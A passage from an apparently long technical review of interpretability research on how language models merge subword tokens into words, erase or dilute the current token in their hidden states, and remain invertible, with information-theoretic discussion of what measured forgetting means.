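The algorithm also split "compositions" into "compos" and "itions" and gave "itions" a score of −0.33. A single token's score is its own drop in probability minus the drops of the two tokens before it, all divided by three. The two tokens before "itions", one of which is "compos", must therefore have lost about 1.0 more probability combined than "itions" did. The algorithm failed to group the word even though the preceding tokens appear to have been strongly erased.

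From the 500 Wikipedia articles, Feucht and colleagues collected every multi-token segment that occurred more than once. Llama-2-7b yielded 1,808 of them, of which 44.9% were multi-token words or names. The rest included fragments such as "enn State". Recall was very low, as the list contained only 1.6% of the multi-token words in the articles and 1.6% of the names. Words that occurred only once were excluded, which must account for some of the misses. Recall fell to 0.2% or 0.3% when the upper layer in the comparison was 5, 13, 17 or 21 instead of 9, while precision hardly changed. The score can therefore suggest units that a model has merged, but the resulting list is far from complete.

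For Llama-3-8b, only 5% of the 892 recovered segments were words or names. Feucht and colleagues attribute the difference to its vocabulary, which is four times as large. If more words have their own token, merging should more often involve expressions such as "gold medalists" or chunks of code. The recovered segments include some of these, but also "game goes in extra time, if the scored", which doesn't seem to be a unit of meaning.

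Splitting the articles at white space gave more multi-token words for Llama-3-8b (91,935) than for Llama-2-7b, although many may be words with punctuation attached. The probes for Llama-3-8b had about a quarter as many training examples per vocabulary entry as those for Llama-2-7b, so noisier probes could explain part of the gap.

### Merging pieces into words

Feucht and colleagues regard erasure as a by-product of detokenization, in which early layers combine the pieces of a word or name into a representation of the whole. The pieces often mean little by themselves. Llama-2-7b's tokenizer, for example, splits "northeastern" into "n|ort|he|astern", none of which refers to north or east, so the model has to learn the meaning of the whole sequence. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) traces the term to 2022 work by Elhage and colleagues on the first layers of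 a language model.

The last token is the natural place for this because attention can't reach later tokens. "Space" may be the start of "Space Needle", "Space Jam" or "Space Station", so the model can't identify facts about Seattle as relevant until it has processed "Needle". *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva et al., 2023) describes a stage of "subject enrichment", in which early layers collect information about a subject at its last token. Later layers then move the requested attribute to the prompt's final position. Feucht and colleagues note that erasure happens at roughly the same depth as enrichment, which fits their explanation but doesn't test it.

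In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) looked for the merged word directly. They split words that have their own token into pieces, such as "cats" into "ca|ts". If the model merges the pieces, the hidden state over "ts" should resemble the embedding of "cats". At layer 15 of Llama-2-7b, the original word's embedding was the closest to this hidden state for more than 80% of words. Three other models with 6 to 8 billion parameters showed a similar trend.

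Words that are split into several tokens have no embedding of their own for such a comparison, so Kaplan and colleagues took the hidden state of a word's last token and inserted it where the word would appear in a prompt to repeat that word. Given states from layers 5 to 7, Llama-2-7b wrote out the full word in 64% of cases, although it had never received such vectors as input in training. The success rate was lower for states from higher layers, and 22.6% of the words could not be recovered from any layer.

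Attention and the feed-forward layers seem to do different parts of this work. In 5,571 two-token words, the second token's attention to the first was high in the first two or three layers, then fell by up to 90%. The feed-forward layers then supply a representation of the word. When Kaplan and colleagues removed the feed-forward outputs that matched the whole word, in about 5% of layers, the recovery rate for split words such as "eat|ing" fell from 85% to 18%. Removing the same number of random outputs had little effect.

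The model also relies on these outputs to use the word. When country names were split in two, it named the right capital in 88% of cases. Removing random outputs reduced this to 74%, and removing the outputs that matched the country reduced it to 41%.

Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, used activation patching to trace the process. In a layer near the output, they compared the hidden state at the last piece of a split word with the hidden state at the same word kept as a single token. The closer the two states were, the more often the model predicted the same next token. After "ad|vanced", Llama-2-7b made nearly the same predictions as after the intact word. After "advance|d", it predicted "raft" and "iet", as if "d" were the start of a new word.

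To separate the two steps of the process, they paired a split that worked with one that failed. Some pairs shared the last piece, as in "po|or" and "err|or". Copying the attention output of layer 1 (the second layer) from the "po|or" run into the "err|or" run moved the final state toward "poor". Across such pairs, this closed 53% of the gap to the successful run. Other pairs shared the first piece, as in "fo|lder" and "fo|od". For these, copying the attention output closed only 1% of the gap, while copying the feed-forward output closed 53%. Attention therefore brings in the earlier piece, and the feed-forward layer combines it with the later one.

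Longer words need a little more depth. Closing 80% of the gap took the layers up to layer 2 for two-token words and up to layer 6 for six-token words. Middle tokens help by passing on information from the first token. Replacing the hidden states of all the middle tokens with those from a failed run lowered the similarity score by 9% in three-token words and by 21% in five-token words.

Busigin and Pinter found both parts of the process in twelve models from eight families. The depth of the process depended on how a model encodes position. Models with rotary encoding, which gives attention the relative distance between tokens, needed one to five layers to close 80% of the gap, while models that learn a vector for each absolute position needed five to ten. If merging causes erasure, erasure should come later in models with learned positions. Feucht and colleagues tested only Llama models, which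 use rotary encoding, so this prediction is still untested.

Other work also finds merging outside the Llama family. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* examined the weights of GPT-2's first attention layer, without running the model, and found structure that supports merging. *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (2026) gave several models text split into single characters. Hidden states at the best layer revealed between 51% and 97% of the distinct tokens that the text would normally have contained, depending on the model and dataset.

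These studies give stronger evidence that models merge a word's pieces than that merging erases them. Busigin and Pinter did not measure whether the pieces fade as the word forms, and they studied only words that also exist as single tokens. Rare words and most names have no single-token version to compare against.

### Overwriting or a change of code

Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model may overwrite tokens such as "Star" and "Wars" when it forms the concept of *Star Wars*. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proves that different prompts almost surely lead to different hidden states, so in theory overwriting can't erase the information completely. The practical question is whether a realistic decoder can still recover the original tokens.

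Merging alone would make a linear probe fail, even if no information were lost. A tokenizer normally splits the same written word in the same way, so if a hidden state identifies the word as "Calgary", the pieces must be "Cal", "g" and "ary", and the conditional entropy of each piece is zero. But to predict "g", a linear probe needs weights that connect the direction for "Calgary" with "g". If each word has its own direction, the probe must learn this connection separately for each word, and most of the tested sequences never occurred in its training text. Its loss would then rise only because its predicted probabilities are further from the true ones.

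Merging destroys information about how a word was cut if "cats" and "ca|ts" lead to identical hidden states. In Busigin and Pinter's successful splits, the two states were close but not identical, with a cosine similarity of about 0.95. The distinction hardly matters in normal text, where the tokenizer always uses the single token.

The experiments by Kaplan and colleagues support the explanation that the model changes how it encodes tokens. The experiments used one of the models that Feucht and colleagues probed. From hidden states in layers 5 to 7, which are within the range where erasure takes place, the model could often write out the tokens that were hard to identify with linear probes. But the decoder here is the whole network, which has learned which words exist, so it might complete a word from partial evidence.

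Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025), in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, give a way to estimate how much such guessing contributes. For each layer of several Pythia and Phi models, they trained one vector that prompts the model to write out a name from the hidden state at the name's last token. The best models reproduced up to 65% of the names exactly, and middle layers worked best. In Phi-2, the last token's embedding was enough to reproduce 33% of the names, compared with 64% at the best layer. Since the embedding contains nothing from earlier tokens, about half of the successes require no merging. Some of these names have only one token, and others are easy to guess from their ending. The rest of the successes depend on information that the layers added.

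As a control, Morand and colleagues tried to recover arbitrary three-token sequences in the same way and succeeded in only 9% of cases. Feucht and colleagues found the reverse pattern with linear probes, which recover neighbouring tokens better in ordinary text than at the end of a name. The comparison is loose because the models differ. Still, one would expect this contrast if the tokens of a familiar name share a code for the whole name, while unrelated neighbours keep separate codes that a linear probe can read.

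A more direct test would train linear probes only on the last tokens of words and names, then test them on new words. If these probes could identify the pieces of a word after the drop, the original probes would have failed because the pieces are encoded in a different linear form at these positions. If the new probes also failed while the model could still write out the word, the information would be in a form from which no simple linear rule can recover the individual pieces.

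The last hidden state of a rare name may actually lack some of the information about its tokens. Morand and colleagues found that success in reproducing a name from this state depended more on how often the name occurs in training data than on its number of tokens. For uncommon names, the state often wasn't enough. When Phi-2 could also attend to the original text, its success rate rose from 64% to 93%. The model can therefore still get the tokens from their own positions, even when the last hidden state doesn't contain them all.

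Models also seem to have separate mechanisms for copying exact tokens and for passing on meaning. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025), researchers disabled 32 attention heads that copy text token by token, and several models then paraphrased passages they would otherwise have copied. *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (2025) applies this distinction to the hidden state at a word's last token. A matrix built from the heads that carry meaning worked best for relations such as a country and its capital, while one built from the token-copying heads did well on changes of form, such as "quick" to "quickly". The state therefore keeps some information about the written form along with the meaning, though this doesn't show that every piece of a long word can be recovered.

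In *Character Information in Language Models*, Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to read individual letters from the hidden states of 16 models in seven families. From the hidden states over a word, the probes predicted its first and last letters better than simple predictors based on its length and set of letters. For the first letter, just over half of this advantage was already present in the embedding, and intermediate layers added the rest. So at least some information about spelling becomes easier to read with depth. But Acharya and colleagues did not separate single-token words from multi-token ones, so their results can't show whether the first letters of a long word remain readable at its last token after erasure.

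## How layers remove the input token

Layers only add to the hidden state, but they can still make the current token's trace fade. A layer can cancel the trace by writing its opposite, or dilute it by writing so much other content that the trace makes up a smaller part of the normalised vector. A layer can also rotate the trace, removing it from one direction and writing the same information along another. Rotation preserves the information, but a component whose fixed weights read the original direction doesn't pick it up.

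### The arithmetic

Suppose the current token is "tea", the next is "into", and the hidden state represents them with two perpendicular directions of length 1. The hidden state starts with 1 unit of "tea". If a layer adds 3 units of "into", the vector's length becomes √(1² + 3²) = 3.16. Scaling it back to length 1 shrinks the "tea" component to 1/3.16 = 0.32, even though the layer removed none of it. If the layer also adds −0.8 units of "tea", 0.2 units remain, the length is 3.01, and the "tea" component after scaling is 0.07.

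| The layer adds | State (tea, into, spare) | "Tea" part after scaling | Spare part after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 into | (1, 3, 0) | 0.32 | 0 |
| 3 into, −0.8 tea | (0.2, 3, 0) | 0.07 | 0 |
| 3 into, −1 tea, 1 spare | (0, 3, 1) | 0 | 0.32 |

A newly trained linear probe could recover "tea" in every row, either with larger weights or along the spare direction. But real hidden states are more crowded. Many researchers think models store more features than a hidden state has dimensions, so directions overlap, and other content can easily obscure a part as small as 0.07. Dilution alone could also explain why the clustering and nearest-neighbour curves fell in the 2019 study of three training objectives.

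Exact cancellation is difficult because a layer reads only a normalised copy of the state. That copy is the same whether the state contains 1 unit of "tea" and 3 of "into" or 10 and 30, but to remove "tea" the layer would have to write −1 unit in the first case and −10 in the second. It can do this only if the state's length is predictable. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) proves that a feed-forward layer can completely delete a stored vector of length 1 by reading it and writing its negative. The proof uses a special normalisation step that first masks out the rest of the state, so it doesn't apply directly to ordinary language models.

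### Neurons that write against their own token

The most specific evidence that transformers cancel the current token comes from neurons in their feed-forward layers. A neuron is one of the numbers between a layer's two matrices. The first matrix determines which hidden states activate it, and the second contains the vector it adds to the residual stream. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, 2023) studied OPT, a family of decoder-only models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. OPT's feed-forward layers set negative numbers to zero, so each neuron is either on or off.

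Researchers used more than 5 million tokens of text to search the lower half of each OPT model for neurons that detect particular tokens regardless of what came before. A detector had to respond to no more than five tokens. It had to be active at least 95% of the time when one of them was present, and these tokens had to account for at least 95% of its activity. The largest model had 5,351 detectors, most of which responded to variants of one word, such as "school", "School" and "schools". No layer covered more than about 1,500 tokens, but successive layers covered mostly different ones. Together, the layers covered over 10,000 tokens, or about a fifth of OPT's vocabulary.

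Voita and colleagues interpreted each detector's output by multiplying its output vector by the unembedding matrix. A "school" detector in layer 10 raised the scores of "girl", "boy" and "district", and most strongly lowered those of "school" and its variants. Over 80% of the detectors lowered the scores of the tokens that triggered them. The researchers concluded that the model explicitly removes the current token, rather than just outweighing it with information that helps predict the next one.

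OPT uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so a vector that lowers the score of "school" also points away from the embedding of "school". This supports their conclusion, but the evidence is correlational because they did not switch off the detectors to see whether the token stayed readable. We also can't tell from the direction of a neuron's output how much of the trace it cancels, and by layer 10 the trace may no longer lie along the embedding.

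Newer models may work differently. Llama, Gemma and Qwen have gated neurons, each of which adds

f(g·x) (r·x) w

to the residual stream. Here x is the normalised hidden state, g and r are two input vectors, w is the output vector, and f is a smooth function that stays close to zero for negative inputs. If w points opposite to r, the neuron reduces whatever it reads along r, provided that g·x is large enough to open the gate. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, compared these vectors in 12 models. The median cosine between r and w was positive in the early-middle layers, so neurons there tended to strengthen what they read, and became negative only towards the top. In Llama-3.2-3B, half the neurons in layers 7 to 11 wrote largely along a direction they also read. Most neurons of this kind strengthened it.

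Gerstner and Schütze take this as a sign that gated models differ from OPT, where the suppression comes early. But the 5,351 detectors make up less than 0.5% of the neurons in the lower half of the largest OPT model, and a similar group in Llama would hardly move the median. The study also used only weights, which don't show whether a given neuron responds to the current token.

### Layers that reverse earlier layers

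Interventions give stronger evidence that layers cancel content, although the content is not always the input token. In *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023) followed the output of one attention head in the first layer of a small four-layer model. They measured how much of this output, b, remained in a later state, a, using the projection ratio a·b/‖b‖². This ratio distinguishes dilution from cancellation. In the "tea" example, the ratio for the original trace is 1 after pure dilution and 0.2 after the partial cancellation.

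The ratio stayed close to 1 through the second layer, then dropped to 0.12 after the third layer's attention, where six of the eight heads wrote in the opposite direction. When the researchers subtracted the first head's output from what these heads use to compute their values, the ratio stayed at 0.91, so most of the cancellation depends on the later heads reading that output. But the cancelled output may contain little information about the input token. The first head appeared to raise the score of words such as "bottom" just as much on unrelated text, so at least part of its output seems to be constant, and cancelling a constant removes no information about the token.

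In larger models, a layer often partly cancels what the previous layer added to the residual stream. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared layer outputs, averaging over about 100,000 tokens. In Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2, the outputs of adjacent layers had an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. If both outputs are equally long, this means the later one cancels a fifth of the earlier one. The effect was clearest in the first two-thirds of the layers. It did not appear between layers further apart, and GPT-2 and Phi models did not show it at all.

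Training produces this opposition. In OLMo 7B, it was absent after 5% of training and had begun to appear after 21%. Feed-forward layers seem to do most of the cancelling, since their outputs opposed those of the preceding attention and feed-forward layers, while attention outputs tended to reinforce one another.

To test whether a layer responds directly to the one before it, Patrawala and colleagues scaled the earlier layer's output up and down. The larger they made it, the more strongly the next layer opposed it. They also calculated how a small change in a layer's input affects its output. Along some directions that the previous layer used heavily, the layer subtracted about as much as the change had added, while along others it increased the change by about half. The cancellation is selective and does not shrink the whole state uniformly.

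The comparison did not include the token embedding, so it does not show how much of the input token these layers cancel. But a layer receives only the sum of everything written so far, so it responds to a direction in the same way whichever component wrote it. If what remains of the token lies along a direction that these layers cancel, it will shrink too.

### Growth of the residual stream

Dilution happens whenever layers add enough unrelated content, so no component has to detect the token. The hidden state's norm, or length, roughly indicates how much the layers have added. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) gives a simple argument for why the norm grows. If L layers each add an independent random vector of length 1, the expected squared length of the sum is L. After 64 layers, the sum is about 8 units long, and each layer's contribution is only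 about an eighth as long. To overwrite the sum, a further layer must write a vector about 8 units long.

If each layer adds a vector whose length is proportional to the state's current length, the state grows exponentially. For example, adding a vector 30% as long as the state, at a right angle to it, multiplies the state's length by √(1 + 0.3²) = 1.044 per layer. After 80 layers, an untouched embedding is only about 3% as long as the state. Exact cancellation is hard for a layer that receives only normalised inputs, so training may more easily produce weights that outweigh old content with new content.

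The measured growth in the norm varies a lot between models. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) reports that, over the layers it analyses, the norm grows by a factor of 4.3 in GPT-2 small, 4.4 in Qwen3-8B-Base and only 1.5 in Gemma-2-2B. A component that the layers left unchanged would shrink to 23% of its initial share of the norm in the first two models and to 67% in Gemma. Averages over positions can be misleading, because the first position can behave very differently from the rest. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) finds a 310-fold peak in the norm at the first position of Llama-3.1-8B, as early as layer 2.

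In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) found that the state also grew rapidly in Llama 3.1 70B on ten maths problems. The outputs of individual layers grew more slowly. Relative to the size of the state, these outputs were fairly steady in the first half of the stack, dropped sharply around the middle and rose again only in the last few layers. Most dilution should therefore happen in the first half, where each layer changes the state more.

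The direction of the outputs changed at about the same depth. After the first few layers, outputs in the first half of the model mostly pointed partly against the existing state, while those in the second half pointed partly along it. Csordás and colleagues interpret this as erasing followed by strengthening, but warn that overlapping features may undermine this interpretation. The cosine also doesn't reflect new features that a layer writes at the same time. Because it compares the output with the whole state, a negative value can come from cancelling anything in that state, including content that earlier layers added.

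Designers of new architectures treat dilution as a defect. *Multi-Gate Residuals* (2026) points out that deeper layers have to write disproportionately large outputs to keep their influence. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) attributes to the Kimi team a design that replaces the plain sum of earlier layers' outputs with a weighted combination. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) instead rescales each output so that it mainly turns the state by a controlled angle.

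A model can dilute its input even if the norm stays constant or barely grows. Turning a vector by 10 degrees towards something new leaves 98.5% of the old part. If each of 48 layers does this, each time towards a new direction, only 48% of the original remains.

### What attention mixes in

Attention dilutes the current token by adding content from other positions. If heads in the first layer add 1 unit each of "poured" and "the", the "tea" part falls from 1 to 1/√3 ≈ 0.58.

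Neighbouring tokens probably cause much of the early dilution. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark, 2024) found that attention in the early layers of GPT-2, Pythia and Phi models goes disproportionately to the previous five tokens. In the first few layers, attention also writes larger vectors than the feed-forward layers.

A head can also attend to its own position and amplify the current token. In a model that *What Survives the Reset* (2026) analyzes, three heads in the first layer attend almost only to the current token. They add a copy of its embedding that is about 32 times as long as the original and makes up 97% of the first feed-forward layer's input. The original embedding is then only a few percent of the state, but the token is still just as prominent. The original embedding's share of the state therefore doesn't measure how much the token has faded.

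*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) provides causal evidence that a model can encode a token in a new form. It subtracted the token's embedding from GPT-2 Small's residual stream just after the first feed-forward layer, and the average loss over 3,000 documents fell slightly, from 3.047 to 3.044. Later layers evidently don't need the original vector, because the first layer has already written the token's identity in another form. A method that looks for the token only along its embedding's direction would find less of it from then on, though the rest of the network could still use it.

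### Tied and untied embeddings

GPT-2 Small has tied embeddings, meaning that it uses the same matrix to embed and unembed tokens. To score "tea" as the next token, the model compares its final state with the embedding of "tea". Any of the current token's embedding left in the final state therefore raises the score for repeating that token, which is rarely the right prediction. This may be why removing the leftover embedding helped slightly.

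The earlier example shows roughly how much removal this requires. If the final normalisation scales the state to length 10, dilution alone gives scores of 9.49 for "into", 3.16 for "tea" and 0 for an unrelated word. The softmax then makes "tea" e^3.16 ≈ 24 times as likely as the unrelated word, but only 0.2% as likely as "into". If a layer has also cancelled 0.8 units of "tea", the factor of 24 drops to about 2. Tying thus creates training pressure to reduce the leftover, but dilution alone already makes "tea" much less likely than "into", and rotation would work as well as cancellation.

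A model can also leave the trace in place and correct the score later. McDougall and colleagues studied a head in layer 10 of GPT-2 Small that does something similar. When earlier layers predict a token that already occurs in the text, the head attends to that occurrence and lowers the token's score. They considered whether such heads form to counteract tied embeddings, but that can't be the whole explanation, because they found weaker versions in Pythia models, which don't tie their embeddings.

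Tying also changes the embeddings that the first layers receive. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) compared tied and untied versions of OLMo-1B, which were trained on different versions of the same dataset. The tied matrix resembled the untied model's output matrix more than its input matrix, probably because most of the training signal early on came from the output side. The paper also used a tuned lens, which applies the unembedding after a learned correction. At the input layer, the lens's prediction was further from the final prediction in the tied model (9.2 bits) than in the untied one (7.0 bits). Lopardo and colleagues infer that the first layers of tied models have to work with embeddings suited to a different purpose.

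Without tying, a leftover input embedding has little direct effect on the score for repeating the token. The average cosine between a token's input and output vectors was 0.012 in the untied OLMo-1B and −0.001 in Pythia-2.8B. Many large models are untied, including Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and the Qwen3 models from 8 billion parameters up. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) lists Gemma-3 and the smaller Llama-3.2 models as tied. Llama-3-8b, one of the two models in which Feucht and colleagues found the sharp drop at the ends of names, is untied, so the current token can become harder to read even without tied embeddings.

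## Whether the input is lost or only harder to read

Cancellation, dilution and rotation can each hide the current token from a probe without destroying it. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou et al.) proves that in a decoder-only transformer, two different prompts almost never produce exactly the same hidden state at the last position. If so, the top hidden state over "tea" in "She poured the tea" still differs from the one over "coffee" in "She poured the coffee". A good enough decoder could recover the words from the hidden state, so it would be misleading to say that the model has forgotten them.

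### The theorem

A map is one-to-one, or injective, if different inputs always give different outputs. The map here takes a prompt, which can be any sequence of tokens up to the model's maximum length, and returns the hidden state at its last position. The theorem has these conditions:

- The vocabulary and the maximum length are finite.
- Hidden states have at least four dimensions, and every layer has at least one attention head.
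- The initial weights come from a continuous distribution, such as a Gaussian.
- Training consists of a finite number of gradient descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1.
- Every operation is real-analytic, which means that a convergent power series describes it near any point.

Under these conditions the map is one-to-one with probability 1 over the random initial weights. The first few layers of a transformer are themselves a transformer, so the result holds after every layer.

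The proof fixes two prompts and considers the squared distance between their hidden states as a function of the weights. This function is analytic because the network combines analytic operations. An analytic function that isn't zero everywhere is zero only on a set of volume zero, just as x² − y is zero only on a curve, which has no area. So the proof only needs one setting of the weights that gives the two prompts different hidden states. If the prompts end in different tokens, those tokens can be given different embeddings, and layers with zero weights pass them through unchanged. If the prompts differ only at an earlier position, one head can attend almost entirely to that position and copy its token. There are finitely many pairs of prompts, so the settings that give any pair the same hidden state still have volume zero in total, and random initial weights avoid them with probability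 1.

Nikolaou and colleagues consider whether training could move the weights into a bad setting. They show that a gradient step, which is also an analytic function of the weights, can't map a region with positive volume to a set with zero volume.

Real models mostly meet these conditions. All 18 models in a survey by Nikolaou and colleagues, including versions of Llama, Qwen and GPT-2, use analytic activation functions. The proof doesn't cover OPT, whose neurons write against their own token, because its activation function isn't analytic. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) extends the argument to smooth optimisers such as Adam, but not to gradient clipping or low-precision training updates, both of which are common.

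The proof also assumes that the model adds a learned vector for each position to the embedding. Llama models use position only when matching queries with keys, which allows an exception. If a prompt just repeats one token, every position has the same value vector, and a weighted average of identical vectors is that same vector. "Tea" and "tea tea tea" would therefore have the same hidden state at their last token in every layer. A special token at the start of the text normally prevents this.

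### The search for collisions

The theorem rules out exact collisions but gives no minimum distance between hidden states. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore compared the last hidden states of 100,000 prompts, or about 5 billion pairs, in six GPT-2 and Gemma 3 models and several others. No pair came closer than their threshold of 10⁻⁶. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance was 0.001 after the first layer, 0.129 halfway through the model and 0.620 after the last layer. The closest prompts were usually pieces of code that differed only in line breaks at the end. The researchers also appended every token in the vocabulary to each of the ten closest prompts, and found no collisions among the resulting 343 billion-plus pairs per model.

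Another test, more relevant to forgetting, used 10,000 prompts, each with 50 tokens of Wikipedia text followed by "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy". The next token is "dog" whichever Wikipedia text comes first, so the model doesn't need to keep that text to predict it. Yet the two closest hidden states in the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B were 6.2 apart.

The hidden states also grow with depth, so the growth in these distances doesn't necessarily make the input easier to read. In Llama 3 and Qwen models, von Strauss found that the smallest distances stayed roughly constant across layers after rescaling by the typical norm of the states. For GPT-2 Small, Nikolaou and colleagues measured the effect of the current token alone by continuing each of 100 prompts with 1,000 different tokens. The smallest distance between continuations rose from an average of 1.85 after layer 1 to 4.64 after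 layer 12, a factor of 2.5. The norm of the state grows about 4.3-fold in this model, so if the two measurements are comparable, the smallest distance shrinks by about 40% relative to the norm.

Coarse rounding can produce collisions. Von Strauss found none when rounding activations to 8 bits, but found a few at 4 bits, mostly in deeper layers. Nikolaou and colleagues found none in models with 4-bit weights, but this is a milder test because rounding the weights doesn't round the hidden states.

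For long prompts, finite precision makes some collisions unavoidable. A hidden state in GPT-2 Small consists of 768 numbers, so at 16 bits per number it can take at most 2^12,288 values. But there are nearly 2^16,000 possible prompts of the maximum length of 1,024 tokens. Almost all of these prompts are gibberish, so ordinary texts need not collide.

### Rebuilding the prompt

Nikolaou and colleagues also built an algorithm, SipIt, that reconstructs a prompt from the model's weights and the hidden states at all the prompt's positions in one layer. The hidden state at position 1 depends only on the first token, so SipIt tries tokens from the vocabulary until one reproduces that state. If this gives "She", it tries "She" followed by each candidate until the state at position 2 matches, and so on to the end of the prompt. For T tokens and a vocabulary of size V, this takes at most T × V tries.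 SipIt tolerates errors in the hidden states as long as they are smaller than half the distance between the hidden states of the closest candidates.

To save time, SipIt uses gradients to decide which tokens to try first. It recovered all 100 prompts, each 20 tokens long, from GPT-2 Small in 28 seconds on average, while trying tokens in random order took about 3,900 seconds. With Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, it tried only about 0.2% of the vocabulary per token. Recovering prompts from deeper layers took only slightly longer.

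The theorem implies that the hidden state at the last position determines the whole prompt, but it doesn't provide a practical way to find the prompt from that state alone. With a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts of 20 tokens. SipIt needs at most a million tries because it recovers the tokens one at a time. Nikolaou and colleagues leave efficient recovery from a single state to future work.

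SipIt identifies each token from the hidden state at that token's position, with the earlier tokens already known. It can do this even in the last layer, where Feucht and colleagues' linear probes are least accurate at identifying the current token, because it recomputes the hidden state that each candidate would produce in this particular text. A linear probe instead applies one fixed rule to every text, so it will miss a trace of "tea" that points in a different direction in every context, which SipIt will still find.

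### What measured forgetting can mean

Suppose the prompt X determines the hidden state Z at the last position, and Z determines X. Then H(X|Z) = 0 and I(X;Z) = H(X), so Z leaves no uncertainty about any token in the prompt. With exact arithmetic, Z therefore contains all the information in the prompt at every layer from the first one up. Its information about the next token is also the same at every layer, because it always equals the information the prompt provides. Measurements that show information about one token falling and information about another rising must then reflect how precisely the hidden state is read, or how easily the method can decode it.

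Researchers had already met this problem in a dispute over whether classifiers compress their input during training. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby sorted each neuron's output into bins and estimated the mutual information between the input and each layer. In networks with tanh activations, the estimate first rose and then fell. They interpreted the fall as compression that helps a network generalise. In 2018 Saxe and colleagues repeated the experiment with ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero but doesn't level off for large ones. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) reports that the compression disappeared, except in a last layer whose activation levels off at both ends.

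*Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2018) showed that the binned estimates had not tracked mutual information. In a deterministic tanh network, for all but a negligible set of weights, the true value is infinite for continuous inputs and equals the input's entropy, H(X), for discrete ones. With 4,096 equally likely inputs, it is ln 4,096 = 8.3 nats throughout training, and the binned estimate approaches this value as the bins shrink. With wide bins, the estimate measures clustering, because it falls when training moves inputs of the same class close enough together to land in the same bins. The cluster labels that Voita and colleagues used also have limited resolution, so their curves need the same interpretation.

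Goldfeld and colleagues added a little random noise to every neuron so that mutual information could change during training. It then reflects how many inputs can still be told apart despite the noise. If a neuron gives four equally likely inputs four clearly separate values, those values carry 2 bits. If training pushes three of the values together until the noise blurs them, only the fourth can be told apart from the rest, and the neuron carries 0.81 bits. In some noisy networks the information fell during training, and its changes always followed how tightly the hidden states clustered. The noise could be small enough not to reduce accuracy. A digit classifier made about 50 errors both without noise and with noise of standard deviation 0.1.

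This didn't end the dispute. *Information Bottleneck* (2021) argues that noisy networks are qualitatively different from deterministic ones, and instead analyses networks with rounded activations, which allow exact calculation. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) treats binning as a way of adding noise and reports compression. But any claim that a deterministic network compresses its input needs a stated resolution.

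The effect of resolution is easy to calculate for a Gaussian signal with standard deviation σ, read through independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation ν. The reading carries

I = ½ log₂(1 + σ²/ν²) bits.

For σ = 1 and ν = 0.1, this is ½ log₂ 101 = 3.3 bits. If a layer scales the signal down to σ = 0.01 before the noise is added, the reading carries only ½ log₂ 1.01 = 0.007 bits. The scaling is invertible, so multiplying by 100 would recover the signal exactly if there were no noise, but it also increases the noise from 0.1 to 10.

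Rounding has an effect similar to random noise, which transformers normally don't add to their hidden states. Many models use bfloat16, a number format with eight significant binary digits. Between 128 and 256 it can represent only whole numbers, so adding 0.3 to an entry of 200 leaves 200. Overlapping content also acts like noise for a component that reads one fixed direction. Dilution can therefore leave that component unable to read most of what it otherwise could about the current token, even if the full vector still identifies the token.

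### Usable information

Precision explains only part of the fading, because a hidden state can also encode a token clearly in a form that a given decoder can't read. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu et al., 2020) introduced usable information, a measure that takes the decoder into account. The paper gives the example of encrypted messages, which have high mutual information with an opponent's plans but are useless to someone who can't decrypt them.

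The definition starts from a set 𝒱 of allowed decoders, such as all linear classifiers. Each decoder f assigns a probability to every value of Y, either after reading Z or with no input at all. Then

H𝒱(Y|Z) = the lowest expected value of −log f(Y|Z) for any f in 𝒱,

H𝒱(Y) = the lowest expected value of −log f(Y) without input,

I𝒱(Z→Y) = H𝒱(Y) − H𝒱(Y|Z).

If 𝒱 contains every possible function, this equals ordinary mutual information. In the earlier example, where the hot drinks are coded as −3 and 3 and the cold ones as −1 and 1, linear classifiers can extract none of the one bit of information about whether the drink is hot, but they can extract all of it if they may also use the square of the number.

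The entropy of a token minus a linear probe's held-out loss is thus an estimate of linear usable information. If the probes came close to the best linear ones, the drop of about 1.8 nats in Kim's 12-layer model was a loss of linear usable information about the previous token. The full vector may still have determined that token.

Usable information can also increase from layer to layer. *Data Checklist* (2024) notes that this doesn't violate the data processing inequality, because processing can make existing information easier to extract without adding any. The next token can therefore become more readable with depth even though the total information about it never grows.

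*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes a related measure, conditional usable information, which counts only what a decoder can extract beyond what another variable already provides. This would be a good way to measure information about the previous token. A probe that detects the current token "tea" can guess fairly often that the previous token was "the", even if no record of "the" remains. Conditioning on the current token would keep such guesses from counting.

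### Control tasks

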